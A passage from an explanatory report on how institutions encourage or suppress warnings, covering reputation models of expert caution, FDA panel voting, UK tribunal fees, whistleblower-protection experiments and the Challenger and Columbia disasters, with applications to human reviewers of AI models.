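Whether reputation makes experts cautious depends on how their careers reward it. Lukyanov (2025), in *Reputation, Risk, and Visibility*, considers an expert choosing between a risky recommendation, whose outcome will reveal something about her ability, and a safe one that reveals nothing. If the audience judges her fairly, the possible rise and fall in her reputation balance out on average. So if her career rewards are proportional to her reputation, she has no reputational reason to avoid the risk. She becomes cautious if a fall would hurt her career more than an equal rise would help it, for instance because one bad year would end her contract, and bold if only stars are well rewarded.

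Lukyanov also finds that making failures more visible weakens caution among experts with high reputations. In his model, an expert earns nothing from an outcome that drops off the record, so a failure that vanishes is worse for her than one that stays on record and only lowers her standing. His example of greater visibility is the registered report, a study that a journal accepts before anyone knows the results and then publishes whatever they turn out to be.

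The equivalent for warnings would be an institution that records well-argued alarms and credits the people who raise them, even when the investigation finds nothing. A public list of people who raised false alarms would also make failures visible, but Lukyanov's result gives no reason to expect it to encourage anyone to speak up. He proposes ways to test his predictions on scientists but has not yet reported any data.

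Senior experts may be the most cautious. In *Reputational Conservatism in Expert Advice* (Lukyanov and Vlasova, 2025), an expert makes the risky recommendation once her confidence in its success reaches her loss from failure divided by the sum of that loss and her gain from success. This threshold has the same form as the speaking threshold with no charge. With invented numbers, a junior expert who would gain 10 from a success and lose 5 from a failure needs to be 33 percent sure, while a senior expert who would gain 4 and lose 12 needs to be 75 percent sure. A bonus of 8 for success would raise the senior expert's gain to 12 and lower her threshold to 50 percent. Experts grow more cautious with reputation only if failure also becomes more damaging relative to the benefit of success. Lukyanov and Vlasova give counterexamples in which this condition fails and the pattern can reverse.

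Whether this caution suppresses warnings depends on which recommendation will later be shown right or wrong. If a warning leads to an investigation that will show whether the reviewer was right, warning is the risky choice, and a cautious reviewer keeps quiet. But if a warning stops the release, no one may ever learn whether it was right. Approval then puts her reputation at risk, and career worries could lead her to warn too often. A panel that advises on new drugs is usually in this second position, because a rejected drug rarely reaches the market, where its use could show that the panel was wrong.

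How thoroughly people follow up on advice can also affect whether experts give it. *Endogenous Vindication* (Lukyanov and Vlasova, 2025) models an expert who must certify a project before a client can carry it out. If the client works hard and the project still fails, the expert can't blame poor execution, so the failure reflects more on her ability. Making effort easier for the client can therefore lead her to withhold certificates permanently, after which no outcome can vindicate her. This happens only for some parameter values, and never when her career rewards rise at least in proportion to her reputation. By analogy, an overseer who investigates every warning thoroughly might deter a few reviewers from giving warnings, but that is a weak reason to investigate less thoroughly.

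### The FDA changes how its panels vote

Drug regulation offers a real-world test of some of these ideas. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) asks panels of outside experts to advise on its hardest approval decisions. Until 2007, members voted aloud in turn around the table, explaining their votes as they went. At a 1999 meeting on the painkiller Vioxx, which its maker later withdrew over heart risks, the chair called first on Dr. Katona, who replied, "I was hoping I wouldn't be the first one for this difficult question."

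From August 2007 the members voted at the same time, usually by pressing electronic buttons, and announced and explained their votes only after the count. The FDA wanted to stop later voters from following earlier ones, and it cited Banerjee's paper among its reasons. The panels only advise the FDA, but *Incentivizing Information Exchange Within Groups*, a study of 563 panel meetings held from 1999 to 2016, reports that the agency followed 97 percent of unanimous recommendations and 82 percent of majority ones.

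Newham and Midjord (2019), in *Do Expert Panelists Herd?*, used the change to estimate how much panelists had herded. They collected 10,466 votes on 813 questions from meetings between 1996 and 2014. Panels voted unanimously 48 percent of the time under the old rule and 29 percent under the new one. A member voting in sequence was also about 6 percentage points more likely to match the vote just before hers. Members voted in seating order, and Newham and Midjord found no link between where members sat and characteristics such as their education, so the matching votes are unlikely to be explained by similar people sitting together.

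More agreement could also mean that the earlier drugs were easier to judge. To separate the two explanations, Newham and Midjord built a model with two types of panellist. One type relies only on her own assessment and what everyone knew before the vote, while the other also considers the votes already cast. The simultaneous votes helped them estimate how accurate panellists were when nobody could copy. They then estimated how much copying would best explain the order of votes under the old rule.

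They estimate that about half of the panellists were willing to vote against their own assessment if earlier votes pointed the other way. Far fewer did so, because the earlier votes often agreed with them or weren't lopsided enough to change their votes. About 9 percent of sequential votes were herd votes, meaning the panellist would have voted differently without seeing her colleagues' votes. On a panel of 13, that is roughly one person per question. Among temporary members, 55 percent were the type who takes account of earlier votes, compared with 38 percent of standing members.

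Nine percent is much less than the textbook cascade would produce. In the sequence where each voter's evidence is 70 percent accurate, about 40 percent of votes go against the voter's own evidence once a cascade has begun. FDA panellists had better evidence (about 80 percent accurate, by Newham and Midjord's estimate), had talked for hours, and gave reasons with their votes. But a single hidden objection can make a divided vote unanimous. When Newham and Midjord simulated panels facing an evenly balanced question, 25 percent of sequential votes were unanimous, compared with 9 percent of simultaneous ones. Under their estimates, simultaneous voting also made the panel more likely to reach the right answer, especially when members' information was poor.

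### Herding or better discussion?

*Incentivizing Information Exchange Within Groups* offers a different explanation for the same change. Under the old rule, a member could expect to learn her colleagues' views during the vote, so she had less reason to question them beforehand. Under the new rule, she had to vote without that information. The study argues that members therefore worked harder to draw each other out before the vote, and that the wider discussion gave them more reasons to disagree.

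The researchers measured the breadth of each discussion by mapping the words in its transcript, with similar meanings close together, and calculating how far the words spread. Discussions became broader after the change. Members spoke for more equal amounts of time, and the share of questions they addressed to a colleague by name rose from 8.0 to 9.9 percent. The share of unanimous votes fell from about 45 to 26 percent. After adjusting for differences in the products, questions and panels, the researchers estimated that it fell from 44.5 to 32.1 percent, and they attributed slightly more than half of this fall to broader discussion. The rest of the fall, which would include any effect of herding, was no longer statistically significant.

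That doesn't rule out herding. The estimate of the remaining effect is so imprecise that it is compatible with no effect or with one larger than the whole fall. Also, no one assigned broad discussions to panels at random, so a difficult drug could cause both a wide-ranging discussion and a split vote without one leading to the other.

Newham and Midjord's estimate has the opposite weakness. In their model, the view that panellists share before voting depends on features of the question, such as how favourable the FDA's own review was, but not on the voting rule. If the new rule also improved the discussion, some of what they count as herding may be the effect of poorer discussion under the old rule. A regulator could separate the two effects by letting panels finish their discussion and then drawing lots to decide whether they vote openly in turn or all at once. Any difference between the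 votes would then come from seeing other people's votes, not from preparing differently.

The larger study also looked at what happened to the drugs. The safety figures below cover new drugs that a panel recommended and the FDA approved. A boxed warning is the most serious safety notice the FDA puts on a drug's label.

| | Sequential voting | Simultaneous voting |
|---|---|---|
| New drugs that panels recommended | 67% (78 of 116) | 72% (155 of 215) |
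| Later withdrawn or discontinued over safety or efficacy | 8.6% (6 of 70) | 3.4% (5 of 145) |
| Approved without a boxed warning but given one later | 33% (14 of 43) | 9% (6 of 68) |
| Approved with a boxed warning that the FDA later strengthened | 22% (6 of 27) | 18% (14 of 77) |

Panels didn't achieve this by rejecting more drugs, which is encouraging. But the numbers are small, and problems with newer drugs have had less time to emerge. When the researchers allowed for this, only the fall in new boxed warnings was statistically significant.

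Even that fall has another possible explanation. Of the approved drugs in the table, 39 percent carried a boxed warning from the start under the old rule and 53 percent under the new one. The panels may have become better at spotting risks in time, or the FDA may have become readier to attach warnings at approval, which would also leave fewer to add later. The study also can't measure the opposite mistake, advising against a good drug, because such drugs rarely reach patients.

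Every panel changed its voting rule on the same date, so no panels kept the old rule for comparison. Anything else that changed around 2007, including tighter limits on members' financial conflicts of interest, could have affected the results. The researchers tried to rule out such causes by looking only at the three years on either side of the change, by comparing meetings with the same chair, and by checking panels on which at least three-quarters of the members had served under both rules. The main findings on unanimity and discussion held up, so a simple change in membership is unlikely to explain them, but a general shift in how the FDA and its advisers thought about drug safety may still explain them.

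### Sealing the first judgment

Both studies support sealed simultaneous judgments, in which everyone commits to an answer before seeing anyone else's. They differ on what else is needed. If the old problem was mostly herding, hiding the votes until everyone had cast one would be enough, even on a panel that never met. If it was mostly poor discussion, members also need time to question each other, and they must know in advance that they will have to answer on their own.

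An AI safety panel could ask each reviewer to write down a probability of serious harm and the main reason for it, reveal all the answers at the same time, and keep the originals even if people later change their minds. Anthropic's survey of 16 staff worked a little like this. The staff answered before anyone followed up with them, so a record of the five less reassuring answers survived. If the company had only asked the group for its conclusion, outsiders probably wouldn't have heard about any disagreement.

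Banerjee's model suggests a less demanding version for panels that must vote in turn, in which the first few people vote without seeing each other's choices. The whole group may prefer this rule before anyone knows their place in the queue, because later voters can then learn from several independent judgments instead of one or two.

Sealing votes works less well if members reveal their verdicts during the discussion. A senior member who opens the meeting by calling the model safe has in effect voted first. A chair can reduce this by asking members to share evidence but hold back their conclusions until the vote. Fear of standing out is harder to deal with, since the FDA's panellists still have to announce their votes by name after the count. A member who worries about being the only objector can't copy her colleagues' votes, but she can try to guess them, and a bonus for matching the majority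 would give her another reason to do so.

Collecting answers separately also has a drawback, because a poorly informed reviewer can no longer follow a better-informed one. Newham and Midjord found that standing members' information was the most accurate, while the patient and consumer representatives' was less so. A patient representative might well vote better by copying a specialist. But an overseer with separate answers can give the specialist's more weight, and she can't recover the representative's view if the representative copied someone else.

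## What happened when institutions changed the cost of complaining?

Unlike the FDA, which only changed how its advisers voted, the British government charged people to complain. Until July 2013, workers could take claims of underpayment, unfair dismissal or discrimination to an employment tribunal for free. After that, they had to pay up to £1,200. The UK Supreme Court struck down the fees in July 2017, so there are four years of records on how workers responded to them.

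### Britain puts a fee on claims

A trade union got employment tribunal fees abolished in the UK Supreme Court case *R (on the application of UNISON) v Lord Chancellor* (2017), where Lord Reed listed the government's reasons for charging them. The government mainly wanted tribunal users to bear more of the cost, but it also hoped that fees would encourage earlier settlements and discourage weak or vexatious claims. A simple claim, such as one for unpaid wages, cost £390, and a more complex one, such as unfair dismissal or discrimination, cost £1,200, with part due on filing and the rest before the hearing. The government's lawyers could not explain to the court how these amounts were set.

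Claims fell by 66 to 70 percent after the fees were introduced, though officials had forecast a fall of only 1 to 5 percent for each £100 of fee. The Ministry of Justice's *Review of the introduction of fees in the Employment Tribunals* estimated that an improving economy would have reduced individual workers' claims by only about 8 percent, and it accepted that the fees had caused a sharp and lasting fall.

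The court found that the share of successful claims had been consistently lower since the fees began. If the fees had mainly deterred weak claims, that share should have risen. The Lord Chancellor, the minister responsible, conceded that there was "no basis for concluding that only stronger cases are being litigated".

The figures behind that concession are less dramatic than it sounds. In the ministry's review, the share of complaints that succeeded fell from 16 percent in June 2013 to 12 percent by January 2014, then recovered to about 13 percent. The share that failed rose from around 20 percent to over 30 percent in two years, but it was already rising before the fees. (The rest were settled or withdrawn.) The ministry concluded that outcomes had not changed significantly. The Law Gazette reported a bigger drop in the official figures for all claims, from 11 percent successful in the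 year before the fees to 6 percent in late 2015. Adams and Prassl argue in *Vexatious Claims* that the fees were unlawful, but they warn in a footnote that one can't tell from the data how the fees affected the quality of claims, because the mix of claims and the economy were also changing. Overall, this is good evidence that the fees failed to improve the average claim, but only weak evidence that they made it worse.

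Even if average quality had stayed the same, a fall of two-thirds would have removed many good claims. Individual workers brought about 54,000 claims in the year before the fees and about 17,000 in the second year after. If 16 percent of the first group and 13 percent of the second succeeded, wins fell from roughly 8,600 a year to 2,200. This estimate is crude because the ministry counts outcomes by complaint, and one claim can contain several.

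### Why the fee missed its target

Adams and Prassl explain the result with a simple model of a worker deciding whether to claim. If p is her chance of winning, B the award, Cw what it costs her to bring a claim that wins and Cl what it costs her to bring one that loses, then her expected gain is

p × (B − Cw) − (1 − p) × Cl.

She brings a claim if this is above zero. The strength of her case affects only p, so a weak claim for a large sum can be worth more than a strong claim for a small one.

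The invented example below compares two workers. If a worker wins, there is a 50 percent chance that her employer pays everything it owes, including her fee, and a 50 percent chance that it pays nothing.

| | Unpaid wages | Discrimination |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of winning | 80% | 20% |
| Award | £500 | £14,000 |
| Fee | £390 | £1,200 |
| Expected gain with no fee | £200 | £1,400 |
| Expected gain with the fee | −£34 | £320 |

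Both workers file claims if there is no fee. The fee deters the one who will probably win, but not the one who will probably lose.

The assumption about payment is plausible. According to the UK Supreme Court, only about half of successful claimants received their full award and about a third received nothing. Tribunals could order a losing employer to refund the worker's fee, which was meant to make the fee close to a deposit that workers lose only if their claim fails, but a worker could win and still not get her money back. If employers had always paid, the wage claim in the example would have been worth £322 and the worker would have brought it.

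Adams and Prassl used survey data on real awards to estimate how many successful claims would no longer have been worth bringing. If workers thought they had a 90 percent chance of winning, 46 percent of wage claims and more than 20 percent of unfair dismissal claims would not have been worth it. At the average success rate for each type of claim, those shares were 51 and 35 percent. Some of their assumptions favour the government, such as the assumption that tribunals always order a refund for a worker who wins.

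The claims that disappeared fit this explanation. By the second year, complaints had fallen by 72 percent in the cheaper fee band and 64 percent in the expensive one, as we'd expect if the cheaper band contained more small claims. The median award in successful race discrimination cases rose from £4,831 to £13,760, and the share of awards under £3,000 fell from 34 percent before the fees to 8 percent by 2015/16. People with small claims had probably stopped bringing them, since discrimination is unlikely to have become so much more harmful in three years.

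The fee also made access to a tribunal depend on people's means. Poorer workers could get discounts, but anyone with £3,000 in savings, including a partner's, had to pay in full whatever their income. A redundancy payment counted as savings, so a woman who had just lost her job could be refused a discount because of the money meant to tide her over. The ministry estimated that about 8,000 people a year with unresolved disputes said they hadn't gone to a tribunal because they couldn't afford the fee. It doubted that this was true of all of them, and suggested that some might have been unwilling to cut other spending.

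Some of the people the government most wanted to deter still brought claims. In a survey that Adams and Prassl cite, several employment judges described an increase in claims without merit, because determined but misguided claimants were willing to pay. These claimants resemble the overconfident reviewer in the threshold model.

Tribunals already had more targeted tools than fees. A judge could strike out a hopeless claim, order a deposit from someone whose case looked weak, or make a worker who had behaved unreasonably pay the employer's costs. Unlike the fees, a deposit order requires someone to look at the claim before asking for money. In the year before the fees, tribunals ordered workers to pay the employer's costs in fewer than 4 percent of the claims that failed at a hearing. Unreasonable behavior is a strict test that excludes people who were merely wrong, but the low rate still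 suggests that there were few vexatious claims to remove.

### Did the strong cases settle instead?

From spring 2014, workers had to contact Acas, a public conciliation service, before they could file a claim, so employers might have settled strong cases early. In that case, the claims that still reached a tribunal would be weaker on average, and many of the missing wins would have turned into settlements.

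There were enough settlements to make this plausible. About 83,000 disputes reached Acas in the service's first year, and its records suggest that about 15 percent, or around 12,000, ended in a formal settlement. That is more than the 6,400 or so wins missing from the rough estimate above. But a third of claims were already settling through Acas before the fees, so many of those 12,000 disputes would probably have settled anyway.

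The success rate had already dropped by January 2014, before the new conciliation service opened, which also suggests that conciliation isn't the full explanation. The fees may not fully explain that early drop either, because cases took about 27 weeks on average and some of those in the January figure may have begun before there was a fee.

The fees seem to have made some employers less willing to settle. Judges reported that employers were delaying negotiations to see whether the worker would pay for a hearing. One said his firm was telling employers they faced much less risk of a claim if they ignored former employees' demands for unpaid wages or holiday pay. An employer settles partly because a tribunal might force it to pay more, and a fee makes that threat less believable. A charge for complaining can therefore also change how the people being complained about behave, because a manager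 who knows her staff will find it expensive to object has less reason to fix the problem before they do.

### Making it safer to complain

Heese and Pérez-Cavazos (2020) studied a change in the opposite direction. Losing a job is one of the costliest forms of retaliation, and unemployment benefits reduce the financial loss. They tested whether workers complained more to the regulator about workplace safety after large increases in these benefits. Complaints, violations and penalties all rose. The effects appeared mainly in firms where poor employee relations and weak internal controls and monitoring suggested that retaliation was more likely.

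This design has an advantage over studying rewards for whistleblowers. More generous benefits reduce what a worker loses if her employer fires her, but they don't pay her for complaining, so they give her little reason to invent a problem. The pattern across firms also makes it harder to argue that workers complained more for some unrelated reason.

The rise in violations and penalties suggests that at least some of the extra complaints were right, but it doesn't show that they were as accurate as the earlier ones. Suppose 1,000 complaints used to expose 400 violations, and after the change 1,200 complaints expose 450. Only a quarter of the 200 extra complaints were right, so the share of complaints that expose a violation has fallen from 40 to 37.5 percent, but inspectors have still found 50 dangers they would otherwise have missed.

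The threshold model predicts something like this. Removing a charge of 3 brings in reviewers who are 17 to 42 percent sure, and they will be wrong more often than those who already spoke up.

Workplace safety is a better test than the number of complaints, because it also reflects dangers that nobody reported. The title of Johnson, Schwab and Koval (2022) states their conclusion: *Legal Protection Against Retaliatory Firing Improves Workplace Safety*. *When Labor Enforcement and Immigration Enforcement Collide* concludes that the opposite change, deterring workers from complaining, makes workplaces less safe.

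People also keep quiet for reasons other than retaliation. Heese and Leonelli (2025), in *The Effects of Regulators Press Releases on Employee Whistleblowing*, point out that employees often don't know a regulator's whistleblowing programme exists, or aren't sure that anyone would investigate a tip. Protecting people from dismissal won't help much if they expect the regulator to ignore them.

### When protection adds noise

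If complaints become safer to make, people may use them to protect themselves. Mechtenberg, Muehlheusser and Roider (2018), in *Whistleblower Protection*, tested this in a laboratory with 600 participants, nearly all students in Hamburg. In each round, one participant played an employer, who could earn extra money by breaking a rule at the expense of a bystander. An employee saw whether the employer had broken the rule and chose whether to report the employer. A prosecutor, who saw only whether there was a report, decided whether to pay for an investigation that would reveal the truth. Finally, the employer could dismiss the employee, who then earned nothing for the round.

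Half of the employees were unproductive, so their employers could make more money by replacing them. Without protection, employers dismissed almost all of these employees, whether or not they had reported anything. They therefore had the most to gain from a ban on dismissing whistleblowers.

The researchers compared several such rules. One protected anyone who filed a report, and was modeled on British and American laws that require only a reasonable belief in wrongdoing. Another protected employees only if an investigation confirmed their reports.

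| | No protection | Protection for any report | Protection only if confirmed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Productive employees who reported real misconduct | 64% | 89% | 80% |
| Unproductive employees who reported real misconduct | 76% | 97% | 92% |
| Productive employees who made a false report | 14% | 38% | 5% |
| Unproductive employees who made a false report | 23% | 81% | 19% |
| Reports that prosecutors investigated | 93% | 65% | 79% |

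Protecting everyone who reported led to more true reports, but also to many more false ones. The share of reports that were correct fell from 71 to 58 percent, and prosecutors responded by investigating fewer of them. For a productive employee, the chance that real misconduct would be both reported and investigated was about 60 percent with no protection (64 percent of 93 percent) and 58 percent with protection for any report. For an unproductive employee, it fell from 71 to 63 percent. The additional true reports didn't help the bystander, because prosecutors were less willing to act on reports. Employers didn't behave any better either.

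This is the best evidence here for the view that easy complaints crowd out good ones, but it also shows that the effect depends on how the protection works. When employees had to be right to keep their jobs, false reports fell to about the level with no protection or below it, while true reports stayed well above that level. The chance of a report and an investigation rose to 63 percent for productive employees and 73 percent for unproductive ones, slightly higher than with no protection.

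Mechtenberg and colleagues don't recommend the stricter rule as a policy, because a real whistleblower might wait years for a court to confirm her report, and the court could get it wrong. Misconduct went up in a further version of the experiment, in which investigations missed 30 percent of real misconduct. True reports fell a little, to 76 percent among productive employees and 86 percent among unproductive ones, though these drops could be due to chance.

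The experiment also gave unproductive employees an unusually strong reason to lie, since a false report was almost the only way for them to keep their jobs. Someone who expects to be laid off soon might be in a similar position, but most people on an expert panel are not. Some productive employees also made false reports, even though employers almost never dismissed them when they stayed silent. Those who always reported falsely were more risk-averse than those who never did, which suggests that they were trying to protect themselves from a dismissal that was very unlikely.

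Cash rewards raise the same question of what the institution is paying for. Supporters point to how much employees know. Mechtenberg and colleagues cite a study by Dyck, Morse and Zingales in which employees exposed 17 percent of 216 frauds at large American companies, more than auditors or the financial regulator did. Critics expect rewards to attract false claims. If an institution pays the reviewer in the threshold model 3 for any warning, she gains even when she is certain there is no danger, because she loses only 2 in reputation for a mistaken warning. If it pays her 3 only when she is right, her threshold falls from 17 to 13 percent and she still loses 2 for a warning she knows to be false. The second reward is better, provided someone can find out whether she was right.

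### From pay disputes to judgments about risk

A worker who claims unpaid wages usually knows whether her employer paid her. The employees in the experiment saw exactly what their employers did, so a false report was a lie. A reviewer who thinks there is a 30 percent chance that a model is dangerous isn't lying when she says so, even though the model will probably turn out to be safe. If an AI company protected only the warnings that it later confirmed, it would leave about 70 percent of honest warnings like hers unprotected. That could silence reviewers who are unsure, even if the same rule works well against liars.

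Complaints about workplace safety are a closer match, because a worker can report a dangerous machine without knowing whether it will ever hurt anyone. But an inspector can usually check the machine against a written standard. Many of the dangers that worry AI reviewers have no agreed standard, and checking for them may take weeks of work by people who disagree about what they are looking for. The safety studies are therefore better evidence about people's willingness to speak up than about how well an overseer could sort the extra warnings. Unemployment benefits would also do much less for a highly paid researcher than for a factory worker, although guaranteeing her salary might have a similar effect.

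The number of complaints matters too. British tribunals received about 190,000 claims in the year before the fees, so even a small share of pointless claims took up a lot of time. An overseer who hears from a few dozen people can read what each wrote and ask questions, which is easier than designing a fee.

The tribunal fees are still a useful warning about whom a flat fee deters. Workers compared the fee with what they could gain themselves, but a successful claim also helps other people by clarifying the law and giving other employers a reason to obey it. Officials had assumed no such wider benefit in their forecasts, and the court held that this mistake had made the fees flawed from the start. Someone who warns about a dangerous model is in much the same position as a worker whose employer denied her rest breaks. That worker had to pay £1,200 for a hearing and might receive no compensation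 if she won, even if all her colleagues got their breaks back.

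## What do past engineering disasters show about suppressed warnings?

The tribunal figures show how many claims a fee removed, but nobody can say what any one of the missing claims would have prevented. A single warning is easier to trace after a major accident, because investigators collect the memos and question the people who wrote and received them. Official inquiries into the loss of the space shuttle Challenger, the loss of Columbia and the crashes of two Boeing 737 MAX airliners did this in unusual detail. For each case, we can ask what the dissenters knew, how good their evidence was, what consequences they faced for speaking up, who could have acted and how long the warning went unheeded.

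### Challenger

The space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch on 28 January 1986, killing seven people. Burning gas had escaped through a joint in one of its booster rockets, which the contractor Morton Thiokol had built. Two rubber O-rings sealed each joint. The joint opened slightly as the rocket ignited, and the rings had to spring into the gap within a fraction of a second, which rubber does more slowly when it is cold.

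Some of NASA's own engineers had objected to the joint early on. According to the Rogers Commission's *Report of the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident*, Leon Ray of NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center wrote in October 1977 that leaving the design unchanged was unacceptable. His branch repeated the objection in memos in January 1978 and January 1979, and the Commission found no reply to either.

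Roger Boisjoly, who worked on the seals at Thiokol, became alarmed in 1985. That January a shuttle had launched with its joints at 53°F, the coldest so far, and hot gas had got past the first ring in two of the main joints. Thiokol then tested how well the rings kept contact with metal as a gap opened. At 100°F they never lost contact. At 75°F they lost it for 2.4 seconds, and at 50°F they still hadn't regained it when the test ended after ten minutes. In June engineers found that on another flight the first ring in a nozzle joint had never sealed, and gas had begun to erode the second.

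On 31 July Boisjoly warned Robert Lund, Thiokol's vice president of engineering, that the same failure in a main joint could cause "a catastrophe of the highest order". He asked for a team to fix the problem, not for a halt to flights, and he based his argument on damage to the rings rather than on cold. Thiokol announced a team within three weeks. By October the team's members were complaining that the rest of the company was holding them up, and Robert Ebeling, a manager, began one report with the word "HELP!" Ebeling came to think that Thiokol should ship no more motors until it had solved the problem, but he later told a commissioner that he hadn't said so "to the right people".

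On 27 January 1986, forecasters expected about 26°F at launch time the next morning. Thiokol's engineers prepared charts, and in a teleconference that evening Lund recommended not launching with the joints below 53°F. NASA staff asked Boisjoly to quantify his concern, and he said he couldn't. George Hardy, a senior engineer at Marshall, said he was appalled by the recommendation but would not launch against the contractor's advice. Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the boosters for NASA, objected that Thiokol was proposing a new launch rule on the eve of a launch and that the shuttle might have to wait until April to meet it.

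Thiokol's managers asked for a break. Boisjoly and a colleague argued their case again with sketches and photographs, until they saw that nobody was listening. A senior vice president then told Lund to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat, and the four managers reversed the recommendation. When the call resumed, NASA asked whether anyone disagreed, and no one spoke.

It is hard to say what the engineers risked by speaking up. None of the testimony in the Commission's account of that night describes a threat to anyone's job. Boisjoly said he had had his say and accepted that managers had the right to decide. The clearest pressure was on the company, since the Commission concluded that Thiokol's managers changed their position to accommodate a major customer. The personal consequences came later, after Allan McDonald, a Thiokol manager who had argued for a delay that night,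 alerted the Commission to the teleconference, as the Online Ethics Center recounts. Thiokol then moved him to a lesser job and restored him only after an outcry in Congress.

The people with the most power to stop the launch never heard the objection. Mulloy phoned Arnold Aldrich, the shuttle programme's manager, at about 11:30 that night to discuss rough seas where ships would recover the boosters. He didn't mention the O-rings, because he considered the matter settled at his level. The launch director later told the Commission that he would not have launched if he had known about the objection.

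### Having to prove that a launch is unsafe

Lund's explanation for changing his mind is probably the most useful part of the testimony. Thiokol had always had to convince Marshall that it was ready to fly. That evening, Lund said, "We had to prove to them that we weren't ready", and he couldn't.

Nobody could have proved that night that the joints would fail. The physicist Richard Feynman, a member of the Commission, pointed out to Boisjoly that rings had been damaged on earlier flights and the joints had held, so a proof that such joints always fail would have been false. Statisticians later estimated from the flight record that the chance of a catastrophic joint failure was at least 13 percent at 31°F, compared with about 2 percent at 60°F. So even a very good analysis could have left the engineers thinking the launch would probably succeed. A 13 percent chance of killing the crew is far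 more than enough reason to wait if the contractor has to show that a launch is safe, but not nearly enough if the engineers have to show that it is unsafe. Reversing the burden of proof therefore pushes the threshold for speaking up towards certainty, even if nobody threatens the engineers.

The engineers had stronger evidence than they presented. The managers compared only the flights with O-ring damage. These included flights at both 53°F and 75°F, so temperature didn't seem to matter. Counting the undamaged flights as well, the Rogers Commission found damage on all four flights with joints at 63°F or below, but on only three of the 20 at 66°F or above. If temperature made no difference, the four coldest flights would all be among the seven damaged ones only about one time in 300.

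Engineers also suspected that leak testing contributed to the damage. By early 1984 NASA had raised the pressure it used to check the main joints for leaks, which could blow holes in the putty that protected the rings, and all four cold flights came after that change. Comparing only the 15 flights after the change, using the Commission's flight table, gives a rough check on whether temperature still mattered. All four cold flights had damage in the main joints, compared with two of the 11 warmer ones. Chance alone would produce that result about one time in 90.

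Mulloy had some reason to complain about a new rule. The only basis for 53°F was that nothing colder had flown, and an agency that lets contractors add limits the night before a launch may never launch anything. Even McDonald could see why NASA disputed that figure, but he couldn't understand why it would accept a launch below 40°F, which he understood to be the lowest temperature the motor was qualified for. Mulloy replied that the 40°F limit applied to the propellant, which stayed warm inside the rocket. If the two organisations had agreed beforehand that the limit covered every part, it would have stopped the launch without anyone having to dissent.

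### When damage becomes normal

The sociologist Diane Vaughan argued in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996) that over several years the people working on the boosters, engineers included, had come to treat damage to the O-rings as normal. Each time they found more damage, they analysed it, decided it was tolerable and flew again, and the next safe landing made the decision look right. Vaughan called this the normalisation of deviance. Her account differs from the familiar one, in which managers overruled their engineers. In her account, the managers that night were following their usual rules rather than knowingly risking lives to keep a schedule. Those rules required numerical evidence, which Boisjoly's observations didn't provide.

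The record from before the teleconference supports her. The designers had expected no hot gas to reach the rings. By 1984 Thiokol calculated that gas could burn away at most 0.090 inches of a ring, and was reassured by a test in which a ring with 0.095 inches missing still sealed. In 1985 a nozzle ring lost 0.171 inches. Marshall responded with a formal launch constraint, and Mulloy waived it for every later flight. In a presentation to NASA headquarters that August, Thiokol recommended a faster effort to fix the seals but said it was safe to keep flying. Even Boisjoly told the Commission that he had been comfortable flying within the range of conditions they had already experienced.

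Her account fits the last evening less well. According to Boisjoly, no engineer in the room at Thiokol spoke in favour of launching, and the managers went ahead anyway. Each account seems right about a different period. The overruling explains the last 15 hours or so, while normalisation explains why the shuttle was still flying with that joint more than eight years after Ray's report, and why nobody had done the analysis the engineers needed. Protecting Boisjoly from his managers might have helped on the last night, but it would have done less in 1984, when few of the people who understood the joint wanted to stop flying.

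Normalisation also makes dissent harder, even when nobody intends it. If an engineer has signed off on the same damage five times and objects the sixth time, she has to explain what is different or admit that she was wrong before.

### Columbia

Seven more people died on 1 February 2003, when Columbia broke up while returning to Earth. During launch, a large piece of insulating foam had come off the fuel tank and hit the left wing. Engineers noticed the strike on film the next day, which left 15 days to find out how bad the damage was.

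The Columbia Accident Investigation Board counted three requests for military photographs of the shuttle in orbit and at least eight other missed opportunities to discover the damage. The group that had spotted the strike made the first request on 17 January, to a shuttle manager who agreed to look into it. On 21 January a contractor's manager asked a NASA official what it would take to get pictures. The official phoned the Defense Department but stressed that he was only gathering information.

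Rodney Rocha, the NASA engineer who helped lead the damage assessment, made the third request, emailing his managers to ask whether they could "petition (beg)" for outside help. The next day Linda Ham, who chaired the mission's management team, asked other managers whether anyone had a requirement for the pictures. She found none and stopped the effort to get them. Rocha wrote an email calling the decision wrong and close to irresponsible but never sent it. He told investigators he hadn't wanted to jump the chain of command.

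His evidence was weaker than Boisjoly's. Analysts had used a computer model called Crater to estimate how deep the foam would have cut into the shuttle's heat-shielding tiles. It predicted a hole deeper than the tiles were thick. The analysts discounted this because Crater usually overestimated damage, but the foam was about 400 times larger than anything in the tests behind the model. The engineer who ran it had used it only twice before. The foam had in fact struck the hard panels along the front edge of the wing. The analysts extrapolated from tests with small pieces of ice and concluded that these panels had probably held.

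The damage team wanted photographs because it didn't know how serious the damage was. But to establish a requirement for them, it had to show that the damage was probably serious, and photographs were the best way to find that out. This is the same reversed burden of proof as in 1986, applied to a request that would have taken very little effort to grant.

NASA had also gradually come to treat foam strikes as a normal repair job between missions. The shuttle's design rules forbade the tank to shed debris, yet debris damaged the shuttle on every flight. In October 2002 a large piece of foam came off the same part of the tank, and NASA still approved the next flight. The Board points out that people who now argued that foam could endanger a crew would have been contradicting a formal review in which many of them had taken part.

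In an email during the mission, Ham wrote that the reasoning in that review was "lousy then and still is". But the Board concluded that her attention had already moved from Columbia to the next launch, which a new finding about foam might delay. NASA was then working towards a space station deadline of 19 February 2004, and headquarters had sent managers a screensaver that counted down to it.

Photographs might not have saved anyone. At a meeting on 21 January, Ham said there wasn't much they could do about damage anyway. Furniss reported that in the spring of 2003 the chairman of the Columbia Accident Investigation Board told Congress nobody knew whether images would have changed the outcome. The Board later described a rescue that might have worked if NASA had known early enough that one was needed. NASA has since given its engineers formal procedures for dissent, but a procedure for taking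 a disagreement to the top would have helped Rocha only if he had been willing to use it.

### The 737 MAX

Two 737 MAX airliners crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. In both, a faulty sensor triggered software called MCAS, which repeatedly pushed the nose down. The most relevant official inquiry is *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), a report by the Democratic majority staff of the House Transportation Committee.

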